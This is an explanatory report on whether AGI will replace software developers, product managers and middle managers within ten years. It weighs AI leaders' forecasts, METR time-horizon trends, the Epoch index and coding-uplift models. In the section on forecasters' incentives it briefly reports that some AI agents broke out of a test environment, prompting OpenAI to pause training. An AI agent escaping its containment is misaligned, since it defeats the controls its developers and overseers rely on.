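# Will AGI automate software, product and management work within ten years? The forecasts and the evidence

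## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. As of late 2026, people still dispute whether any system qualifies. Many in the technology industry expect one that does within about ten years. Some of them argue that AGI will write software, decide what software to build and coordinate the work, so a company that trains beginners today is preparing them for jobs that will soon be gone.

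The argument contains four predictions:

1. AGI arrives within ten years, so by about the end of 2036.
2. It can do the work of software developers, product managers and middle managers.
3. Firms use it in place of those people.
4. Firms therefore have no need to train juniors, meaning people at the start of one of these careers.

Any claim in the list could be false even if every claim above it is true. AGI could arrive without being able to do these jobs in full, because "most" cognitive work leaves room for exceptions, perhaps including settling disputes between departments. Even if it could do the jobs in full, firms might keep their employees because the system costs more than their salaries, because a regulator requires human approval, or because they would rather keep their developers and ship three times as much software. A firm could also replace most of its developers and still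 need to train new ones. If it goes from a hundred developers to ten, it will still need trained replacements when those ten retire or leave.

The probabilities multiply, so someone who gives each of the four predictions an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones come true, should give the whole chain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. (The 80% is only for illustration.) But the pessimists about junior jobs could be right even if the chain fails. Beginners tend to get the simpler tasks, and firms might stop hiring them because of AI that falls well short of AGI, so showing that AGI is far off would not by itself show that a junior career is safe.

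### The three jobs

A software developer turns a request into working code. Suppose customers of an online shop complain that a discount code fails at checkout. The developer reproduces the fault, looks for its cause in a large body of code that other people wrote, changes a few lines, and adds an automatic test that will catch the fault if it returns. Once a colleague has reviewed and approved the change, it goes live, and the developer watches for anything else that breaks. Bigger requests start out vaguer. If the request is to let customers split a payment between two cards, the developer has to work out what data to store, which other systems to change, and what happens if the second card fails.

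Juniors normally begin with small faults like the discount code, and they learn much of the job when a senior criticises their changes in detail. Over some years their assignments grow from a fix to a feature to a whole system, until they review other people's changes and are responsible for the design. The British civil service describes a similar progression in Government Digital and Data's *Skills A to Z*, which grades skills at four levels: awareness, working, practitioner and expert. In accessibility, which means making a service usable by people with, for example, poor eyesight, someone at the lowest level helps to fix problems "under the direction of others".

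A product manager decides what the developers should build, and in what order. At the shop, that means reading complaints, interviewing customers, and checking how many of them abandon their baskets. It also means deciding that split payments come before the redesign the sales director has already promised a client, and telling the sales director so. An advertisement for a lead product manager in British government, published by the industry association Manchester Digital, lists similar duties: assessing what users need, deciding which needs to meet, coordinating with other teams, and coaching other product managers.

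Product managers progress from organising their own work to influencing others. In *Associate Product Manager*, a job profile from FEDIP, Britain's professional federation for health informatics, beginners practise planning their own work and learn about neighbouring technical areas. FEDIP's *Product Manager*, one level up, adds practice in negotiation, and its *Lead Product Manager* includes coaching and leading teams. Such descriptions have tended to change slowly. Blanchard (2025) noted in *Updating the product manager role and skills* that many of the government's digital roles had stayed largely the same since 2017.

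Middle managers sit between the executives who set goals and the people who do the work. A manager of eight developers might spend a week finding out why a release is late, agreeing with a director which feature to drop, talking to a developer whose work has slipped, and interviewing a candidate. Little of this work produces a document that anyone could grade. The manager's main role is to be the person others can hold responsible. Government Digital and Data's *Delivery manager* summarises the job as being "accountable for the delivery of products and services".

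That role has four levels, starting with an associate. The post above it, described in Government Digital and Data's *Programme delivery manager*, covers complex products that several teams build together. It has a single level with no beginner's grade, so people presumably reach it from other jobs. Product managers are one source. According to the *Product Management Handbook*, an online guide to the profession, senior product managers increasingly work in middle management, where they have "influence, not authority" and look after the performance and development of others. So a firm that stops hiring junior developers and product managers also loses some of its future middle managers, even if it never meant to affect management.

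### What counts as AGI

The term AGI predates the current AI boom. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, traces one definition to work on international security in 1997. It covered systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The best-known definition today is based on paid work and comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how much is "most". A weaker definition, which covers only cognitive work and requires systems to match people rather than outperform them, fits an argument about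 office jobs better.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic effect. An AGI must have "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, vision and the storage of long-term memories, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. A system with 90% overall but zero for memory would, they warn, have a kind of amnesia, which would be a handicap in a job. They also state that the score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

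Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Although the two sound nearly identical, the researchers' median dates for them are more than sixty years apart.

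Forecasting websites define AGI in yet another way, because they need a rule for scoring predictions. Metaculus, which pools many forecasters' predictions, uses four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds them too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind, but also too lax because an AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

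Suppose a system appears in 2031 that does most office work better than experts, but keeps no memory of a project after it ends, costs more per hour than a clerk and cannot wire a house. A reasonable person could say that it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. It would not meet the psychological definition, because of its missing memory, and it would not count as HLMI, because of its cost and its inability to do the wiring. Three forecasters, each using a different one of these definitions, could therefore foresee this same system from the same evidence and give three different dates.

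Such disputes have already happened. In 2023 researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether its newest model met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

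The term is still useful. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say which step takes them into the cloud, but they can plan for being inside it. The term is most useful when AGI is still far off and becomes least useful near the boundary, which is roughly where the debate stood in 2026.

### Capability, deployment and replacement

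Most of the systems behind the present debate are agents, programs built around an AI model that take a goal, operate a computer to reach it, look at the result and try again. Given the complaint about the discount code, a coding agent can search the code, write the fix and a test, run the test and submit the change for review. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does and produces finished documents and presentations. Fried lists examples from the launch: it formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game, laid out a circuit board and filled in a draft tax return from a wage statement. Demonstrations like these don't measure how often agents make serious errors in ordinary use.

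Examples like these are evidence of capability, which means that a system can do the task. Deployment means that firms use it, and replacement means that a job disappears. At the shop, the agent is capable if it can repair the checkout. The shop deploys it by routing all checkout faults to it and having a developer approve the repairs. If the shop then closes that developer's position, the agent has replaced the developer. The shop could equally have the developer build the split-payment feature that nobody had time for. A firm can also cut staff before the software works, in the expectation that it will.

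Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed and having measurable effects on society. As contrasting precedents, they cite the two to four decades American factories took to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, and the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast effects, so a forecast of AGI in 2030 and a forecast of no great change in the labour market before 2045 can both be right.

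Automating tasks is also different from eliminating jobs. Economists define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI can do or speed up, which is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost. If AI can do 70% of the work of a team of ten developers, the firm might keep three of them, or keep all ten and build more. It might also find that checking the AI's work takes much of the time saved.

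There is disagreement about whether a job is more than its tasks. 80,000 Hours treats occupations as bundles of tasks, and on that view a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and jobs debatable. A job arguably also includes noticing what needs doing and being accountable for the result. Noticing could be counted as another task, which a machine may learn. Accountability is harder to hand over, because it depends on whom customers, courts and colleagues are willing to hold responsible.

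The RAND report is an example of a task moving from people to AI. Language models wrote most of its text in late 2025. The four human authors set the outline, checked the facts and corrected citations, including some to papers that did not exist. They say this let a small team produce a more thorough report faster. The researchers kept their jobs, though a few years earlier some of the drafting might have gone to a junior analyst.

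### How to read a date

A forecast of when AI will reach a given level (people in the field call it a timeline) is best given as a probability for each date. Here is an invented one:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2031 | 35% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2036 | 56% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The forecast's median is the end of 2034, which means the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then. The most likely three-year period is earlier, from 2029 to 2031, with a probability of 25%. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2070, leaving 10% of the probability on either side. A newspaper would probably print "AGI by 2034", and most readers would take that to mean 2033 to 2035. Forethought describes how the public usually mistakes a forecaster's median for a deadline.

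Confusing the median with the mode, the single most likely year, can distort reports of how a forecast has changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers compared the group's old mode with a newer figure based on medians. Part of the change the newspapers reported therefore came from switching statistics.

The whole distribution matters more than its midpoint for the question of juniors. The invented forecaster gives a 56% chance of AGI within ten years, so the first of the four predictions has a 44% chance of being wrong. By the same forecast, a junior who starts at the end of 2026 and needs five years to become a senior has a 65% chance of getting there before AGI arrives.

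## Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies

The heads of the leading AI companies usually give a range of years for AGI in an interview, and seldom give a probability for each date. They also mean different things by "AGI". The table lists what six of them said in 2026.

| Who | When | Forecast | What arrives | Jobs named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | September | It may already be here | AGI, with the definition left to the listener | None |
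| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | July | "Very close" | AGI, a term he soon afterwards dismissed | None |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | October | Two to three years | A system with every human cognitive ability | Junior posts and internships (in January) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January | One to two years, perhaps a little longer | AI better than people at everything | Software developers; half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
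| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | February | 12 to 18 months | AI that does most professional work at a computer | Lawyers, accountants, project managers, marketing staff |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | January | By the end of 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than any single person | None |

All six put their milestone well before the end of 2036, but none mentions product managers or middle managers in these statements. Suleyman comes closest by mentioning project managers, many of whom schedule work without supervising anyone.

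Suleyman gave his forecast to the Financial Times, and Fortune reported it in February. It covers more office work than the others, and it will be among the easiest to check because the later of his two deadlines falls in August 2027. The forecast is about tasks, so it could prove correct even if all accountants still had jobs.

Musk made his prediction at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Two months earlier, he had told an investment forum that work would become optional in ten to twenty years. So even he, with one of the earliest dates in the table, expects at least eight years between AI that is smarter than any person and an economy that doesn't need people to work.

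### OpenAI and the word AGI

In July Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's main model at the time, was already near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙), a Chinese summary of the interview. Around the start of September he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term". Both phrases come from a weak source, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that lists the Guardian among its sources.

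Within days, Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. "I think we're there," he told reporters, as quoted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the charter's wording about economically valuable work. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that the term is now marketing. The term used to matter legally because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause that depended on AGI. Brockman pointed out that this trigger no longer exists, so OpenAI can now announce AGI without contractual consequences.

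Researchers disagree on whether he is right. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who believes AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, has used Astra and finds it does nothing he couldn't do himself, although it is faster.

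Brockman's announcement is less useful for forecasting jobs than it sounds. If AGI has arrived in his sense, the first of the four predictions has already come true, yet companies still employ developers and managers.

### Hassabis moves his date closer

Hassabis changed his forecast the most during the year. At Davos in January he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, also quotes him as saying "five to 10 years". The two estimates don't quite fit together, since that range starts in 2031, but ranges given in interviews are too rough to calculate much from.

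Even so, Demis Hassabis's forecasts have clearly shortened. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the later ones. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he told an audience at Stanford three to five years, give or take one. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years. The far end of his range moved from early 2036 to late 2029 in nine months. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that news outlets give different figures for Hassabis's earlier forecasts, so the exact path is open to dispute.

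His reasons for the change are less clear. Kahn reports that in January Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and that he listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Neither account of the October interview mentions a breakthrough that filled these gaps. 澎湃新闻 suggests that one reason was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs. But the company was still preparing its first trial in humans, and progress in drug design would be weak evidence about office work.

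Hassabis also defines AGI more strictly than the claim about office jobs requires. He means a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Hardly any product manager could pass that test, so if Hassabis is right about the date, AI could be good enough for most office jobs before 2028 or 2029.

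His forecast for jobs is nevertheless milder than Amodei's. In the Davos conversation, which the World Economic Forum published as a transcript, he expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs and internships during 2026, and said he could already sense a slowdown in hiring. He also expected new and perhaps better jobs to make up for this over roughly the next five years. He advised undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools, which he thought might prepare them for a profession better than a traditional internship would. He made no forecast for the time after AGI, which he called "uncharted territory". He then put AGI five to ten years away, so his forecast of new jobs covered most of the time before it. On the dates he gave in October, that time ends by 2029, before a student who started university in 2026 could graduate and gain much experience.

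### Amodei's forecasts about jobs

Amodei has said more than the others about which jobs AI will eliminate. In his best-known forecast, he told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the danger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, describes his later statements. In November 2025 Amodei spoke on television about entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would start with the least skilled work and move upwards, and might create a permanent class of people with very low wages or no job.

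At Davos that month he said AI might be "six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, which would mean January 2027 at the latest. He said some engineers at Anthropic had told him they no longer wrote any code, and only edited what the model produced and did "the things around it". He could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior level and then at the intermediate level. The intermediate level here seems to mean technical staff with some experience rather than middle managers.

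Press reports can make such forecasts sound more certain and more drastic than they were. Kahn reported that Amodei told a Davos audience that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. In the transcript, Amodei says that models "might" do "most, maybe all" of developers' work, and the job losses he mentions are at entry level. He may have spoken more strongly elsewhere in Davos.

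In the transcript, he also explained why he gives two sets of dates. He expected AI to be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, but kept the range of one to five years for the job losses because they would lag behind AI's abilities. Labour markets adapt, as they did when most people left farming for factories and later for offices, but he fears that AI will improve faster than workers can find other work.

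In May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will move to the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper software could similarly lead firms to order much more of it.

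Whether developers keep their jobs depends on how much demand for software grows. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of ten developers, and each now spends the whole day on the rest. Together they can produce ten times as much as before. The firm needs all ten only if it can use ten times as much software. If demand triples, three developers are enough. The argument that higher demand will save jobs also assumes that AI stops at 90%. If AI later learns to do 99%, each developer can produce a hundred times as much as originally, and demand has to grow by the same factor to keep all ten employed. At 100%, no work is left for developers, however much demand grows.

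In June, a month later, Amodei was pessimistic again. He suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Lichtenberg treats the May remarks as a retreat and the June remarks as a new escalation. They could also describe two stages, in which people move to the remaining work while AI still can't do everything, then lose that work once AI improves. On that reading, Amodei's forecast depends on how long the first stage lasts, which his range of one to five years leaves uncertain. The first year has passed without the rise in unemployment he warned of, as Anthropic's own head of economics has pointed out.

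### The reasoning they share

The leaders of AI companies differ on dates but make much the same argument. They say that AI has been improving steadily, and that it learns to write code early because a computer can check code. It then speeds up AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments. That research produces better AI, which learns the rest of office work.

Many tests of ability show that the models have improved steadily so far. Amodei also cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and which he believes rises with the models' ability. Revenue shows that customers find the product worth paying for, but not whether they use it in place of employees. It is an assumption that either trend will continue, and Amodei himself said it would be "crazy" if revenue kept growing at that rate.

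A good explanation for why coding came first is that software can be tested automatically. An automatic test can check within seconds whether a repair to the online shop's faulty discount code works. A company training a model can have it attempt thousands of repairs, run the tests on each, and reinforce whatever led to a success, all without a person looking at the code. Hassabis says the same about mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof. He contrasts both with chemistry and physics, where checking a prediction may take an experiment. There is plenty of evidence that AI now writes a great deal of code, but "most, maybe all" of a developer's work also includes finding out what the customer wanted, which no automatic test covers.

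Whether AI speeds up AI research can partly be measured. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained with earlier models playing a significant role in supervision. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, reports that the company also demonstrated that Astra could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work. Outsiders have begun to check such statements. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help.

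The short timelines depend on what Amodei and Hassabis call closing the loop, in which each generation of models builds a better one with little or no human work. Nobody has shown this yet. Amodei concedes that AI can't speed up every part, since companies still have to manufacture chips and wait for training to finish. In a hypothetical research project where coding takes half the time, making coding ten times faster would still leave the whole project taking 55% as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the speed, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments or the time each one takes. Hassabis calls the full loop "an unknown" and thinks that in some fields it may already require AGI, in which case it could not be what produces AGI.

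The last step, from code to the rest of office work, has the least evidence behind it. When the product manager at the shop puts split payments ahead of the redesign, nobody finds out for months whether that was right, and even then sales may have changed for other reasons. So a company can't train a model on thousands of such decisions in an afternoon. The industry argues that a sufficiently capable AI would pick up this judgement too, much as an able person does when changing careers. That is plausible, and models did learn many things that nobody trained them to do. But the reason to expect coding to be automated first is also a reason to expect management to take longer, and nobody in the table has estimated how much longer.

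Even if every step holds, firms still have to put the AI to work, and Sam Altman, one of the six, has changed his mind about how quickly that happens. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈：AI瓶颈正从模型智能转向人类行为惯性* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview, Altman had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after it appeared in 2023. Three years later he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. As an example, he said that although he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

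### Do they profit from short dates?

Critics object that these forecasters have money at stake. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that companies define AGI to suit their finances, and that the promise of AGI helps them raise billions in investment while avoiding accountability. Forecasting an early date for AGI also helps sales, because an executive who believes that AI will soon do a developer's whole job has a reason to buy a coding agent today.

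On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering, and by the end of the first day of trading the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. TIME had put its annualised revenue in August at more than $65 billion, so investors were paying up to 27 times that figure. That price makes sense only if they expect enormous growth, and AI that can do the work of most office employees is one of the few products that could produce it. Nine days before the sale, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The company was therefore giving buyers of its shares a forecast, but investors can sue over a misleading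 filing, so it had reason to be more careful there than in a talk at Davos.

Amodei's forecasts did not become steadily more dramatic as the offering approached, as one might expect if it had driven them. He made the famous one eighteen months earlier, softened it in May 2026 and hardened it again in June. This is weak evidence in his favour, because AI companies are nearly always raising money, and Anthropic was in the middle of a funding round when he spoke in January. Hassabis is a useful comparison, since Google has other large businesses to pay for its research. In January he gave a much later date than Amodei, as the critics would predict. By October he had moved most of the way towards Amodei's date, although he had no share sale to promote.

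AI company leaders see models before release, so they know things outsiders don't, as their defenders point out, but this advantage probably amounts to months. In August, TIME's reporter learned what Astra could do, and paying customers had it in September. Early access to the next model helps leaders predict 2027 but is of little use for predicting 2035. It also gives them no special insight into how quickly a bank or a hospital will reorganise its staff, which Altman admits he got wrong.

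A second reply is that people who only wanted to sell would not keep warning that their product is dangerous. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) presents Altman as one of several AI leaders who expect more alarming AI behaviour within weeks or months. Altman insists in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety must determine how fast the company moves, whatever the business pressure. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer slower progress, and Amodei blamed competition with China for Anthropic not slowing down.

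Warnings about jobs are poor evidence that AI leaders believe what they say, because the warnings also advertise their products. An employer who hears that AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs can infer that it could save half of those salaries. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training of a more powerful model after some of its AI agents broke out of a test environment, and it held back Astra for extra safety tests while Anthropic was ahead of it in revenue. These decisions suggest that OpenAI believes its systems are powerful and hard to control, but it could still be wrong about when AI will replace product managers.

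Sceptics can have a financial interest too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative. That doesn't make him wrong, and Amodei's financial interest doesn't make Amodei wrong either. It is reasonable to give less weight to the word of a forecaster with a financial interest and more to any evidence he offers that others can check. Six similar forecasts from company leaders are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the leaders watch the same trends, compete for the same investors and mostly reason in the same way.

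## Forecasts built from measured trends

Some forecasters publish the measurements and arithmetic behind their dates. They pick a quantity that grows as AI improves, measure its present size and how quickly it doubles, and decide how large it must be before AI could, say, replace a software engineer. If the quantity keeps doubling at the same rate, the wait is:

months = doubling time × log2(required value ÷ present value)

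Here log2 gives the number of doublings. Growing from 5 to 40 takes three doublings, so at four months per doubling the wait is a year. People disagree about the inputs far more than about the formula. The required value is usually the hardest input to defend, because nobody has yet seen an AI that meets it.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

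To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It averages the times of the successful attempts to get the length of each task. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each, and a program marks the results. Finally METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

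log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. METR finds the task lengths at which p is 50% and 80%.

Suppose a hypothetical agent's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If it succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, it succeeds 67% of the time at four hours, 80% at two hours and 33% at sixteen. Its 50% horizon is therefore eight hours and its 80% horizon is two. Its 99% horizon would be only about five minutes. That number would matter most to an employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

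The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of about that length, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. But METR was running out of difficult tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

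*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly progress overtook one careful forecast. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to reliably distinguish one leading model from the next, and METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

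In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports its headline results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, although she was forecasting results on the older tasks.

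The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for these errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

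In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if the same multiple represented different amounts of progress in the past, it may do so again between a week and a year, and nobody has enough tasks of that length to find out.

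If the trend continued anyway, the horizon would reach a working year of about 50 weeks around July 2028, 5.6 doublings after reaching a working week. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2030.

It is unclear what AI could do for an employer at that point. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and its human testers are new to them. Someone new to the online shop might need a day to repair the discount code, while the developer who built the checkout needs an hour. METR therefore compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. A developer's year consists mostly of shorter jobs and conversations, linked by what the developer remembers of them.

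Forecasters have had to guess what horizon full coding automation requires. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. The group later conceded that perhaps no finite horizon is the right requirement.

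### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the whole table of results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. This means a model from 2024 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

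The drawback is that a point has no everyday meaning. An eight-hour task is easy to picture, but nobody can say what office work a model scoring 170 could do that one scoring 160 couldn't. Ten points near the top of the scale also may not represent as much improvement as ten near the bottom.

Epoch AI's overall capabilities index lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year for two years. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 that autumn and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164, so the overall index can be a misleading guide to the future of developers' jobs.

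In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for Astra. Astra's score had presumably changed because Epoch refits the scale as results come in. The five-point gain in about two months was twice what the trend predicted, but one release can't establish a new trend. The shape of the curve matters as much as its latest point, because curves that agree closely over a few years of data can lead to very different forecasts for 2030. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted seven shapes to the scores, from a straight line to an exponential.

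### A date from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It forecasts three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI so good that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
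- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, which need only match people in general and only at most of this work.

In August 2026 the group began to give most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1, the part AI adds, and assumes this part grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder.

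The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, it reaches 19 after 21 months, in May 2028. Uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. These intermediate values make the forecast easy to test early, if somebody can measure uplift.

So far nobody has measured it well, and the result depends heavily on the starting value:

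| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Uplift at Automated Coder | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

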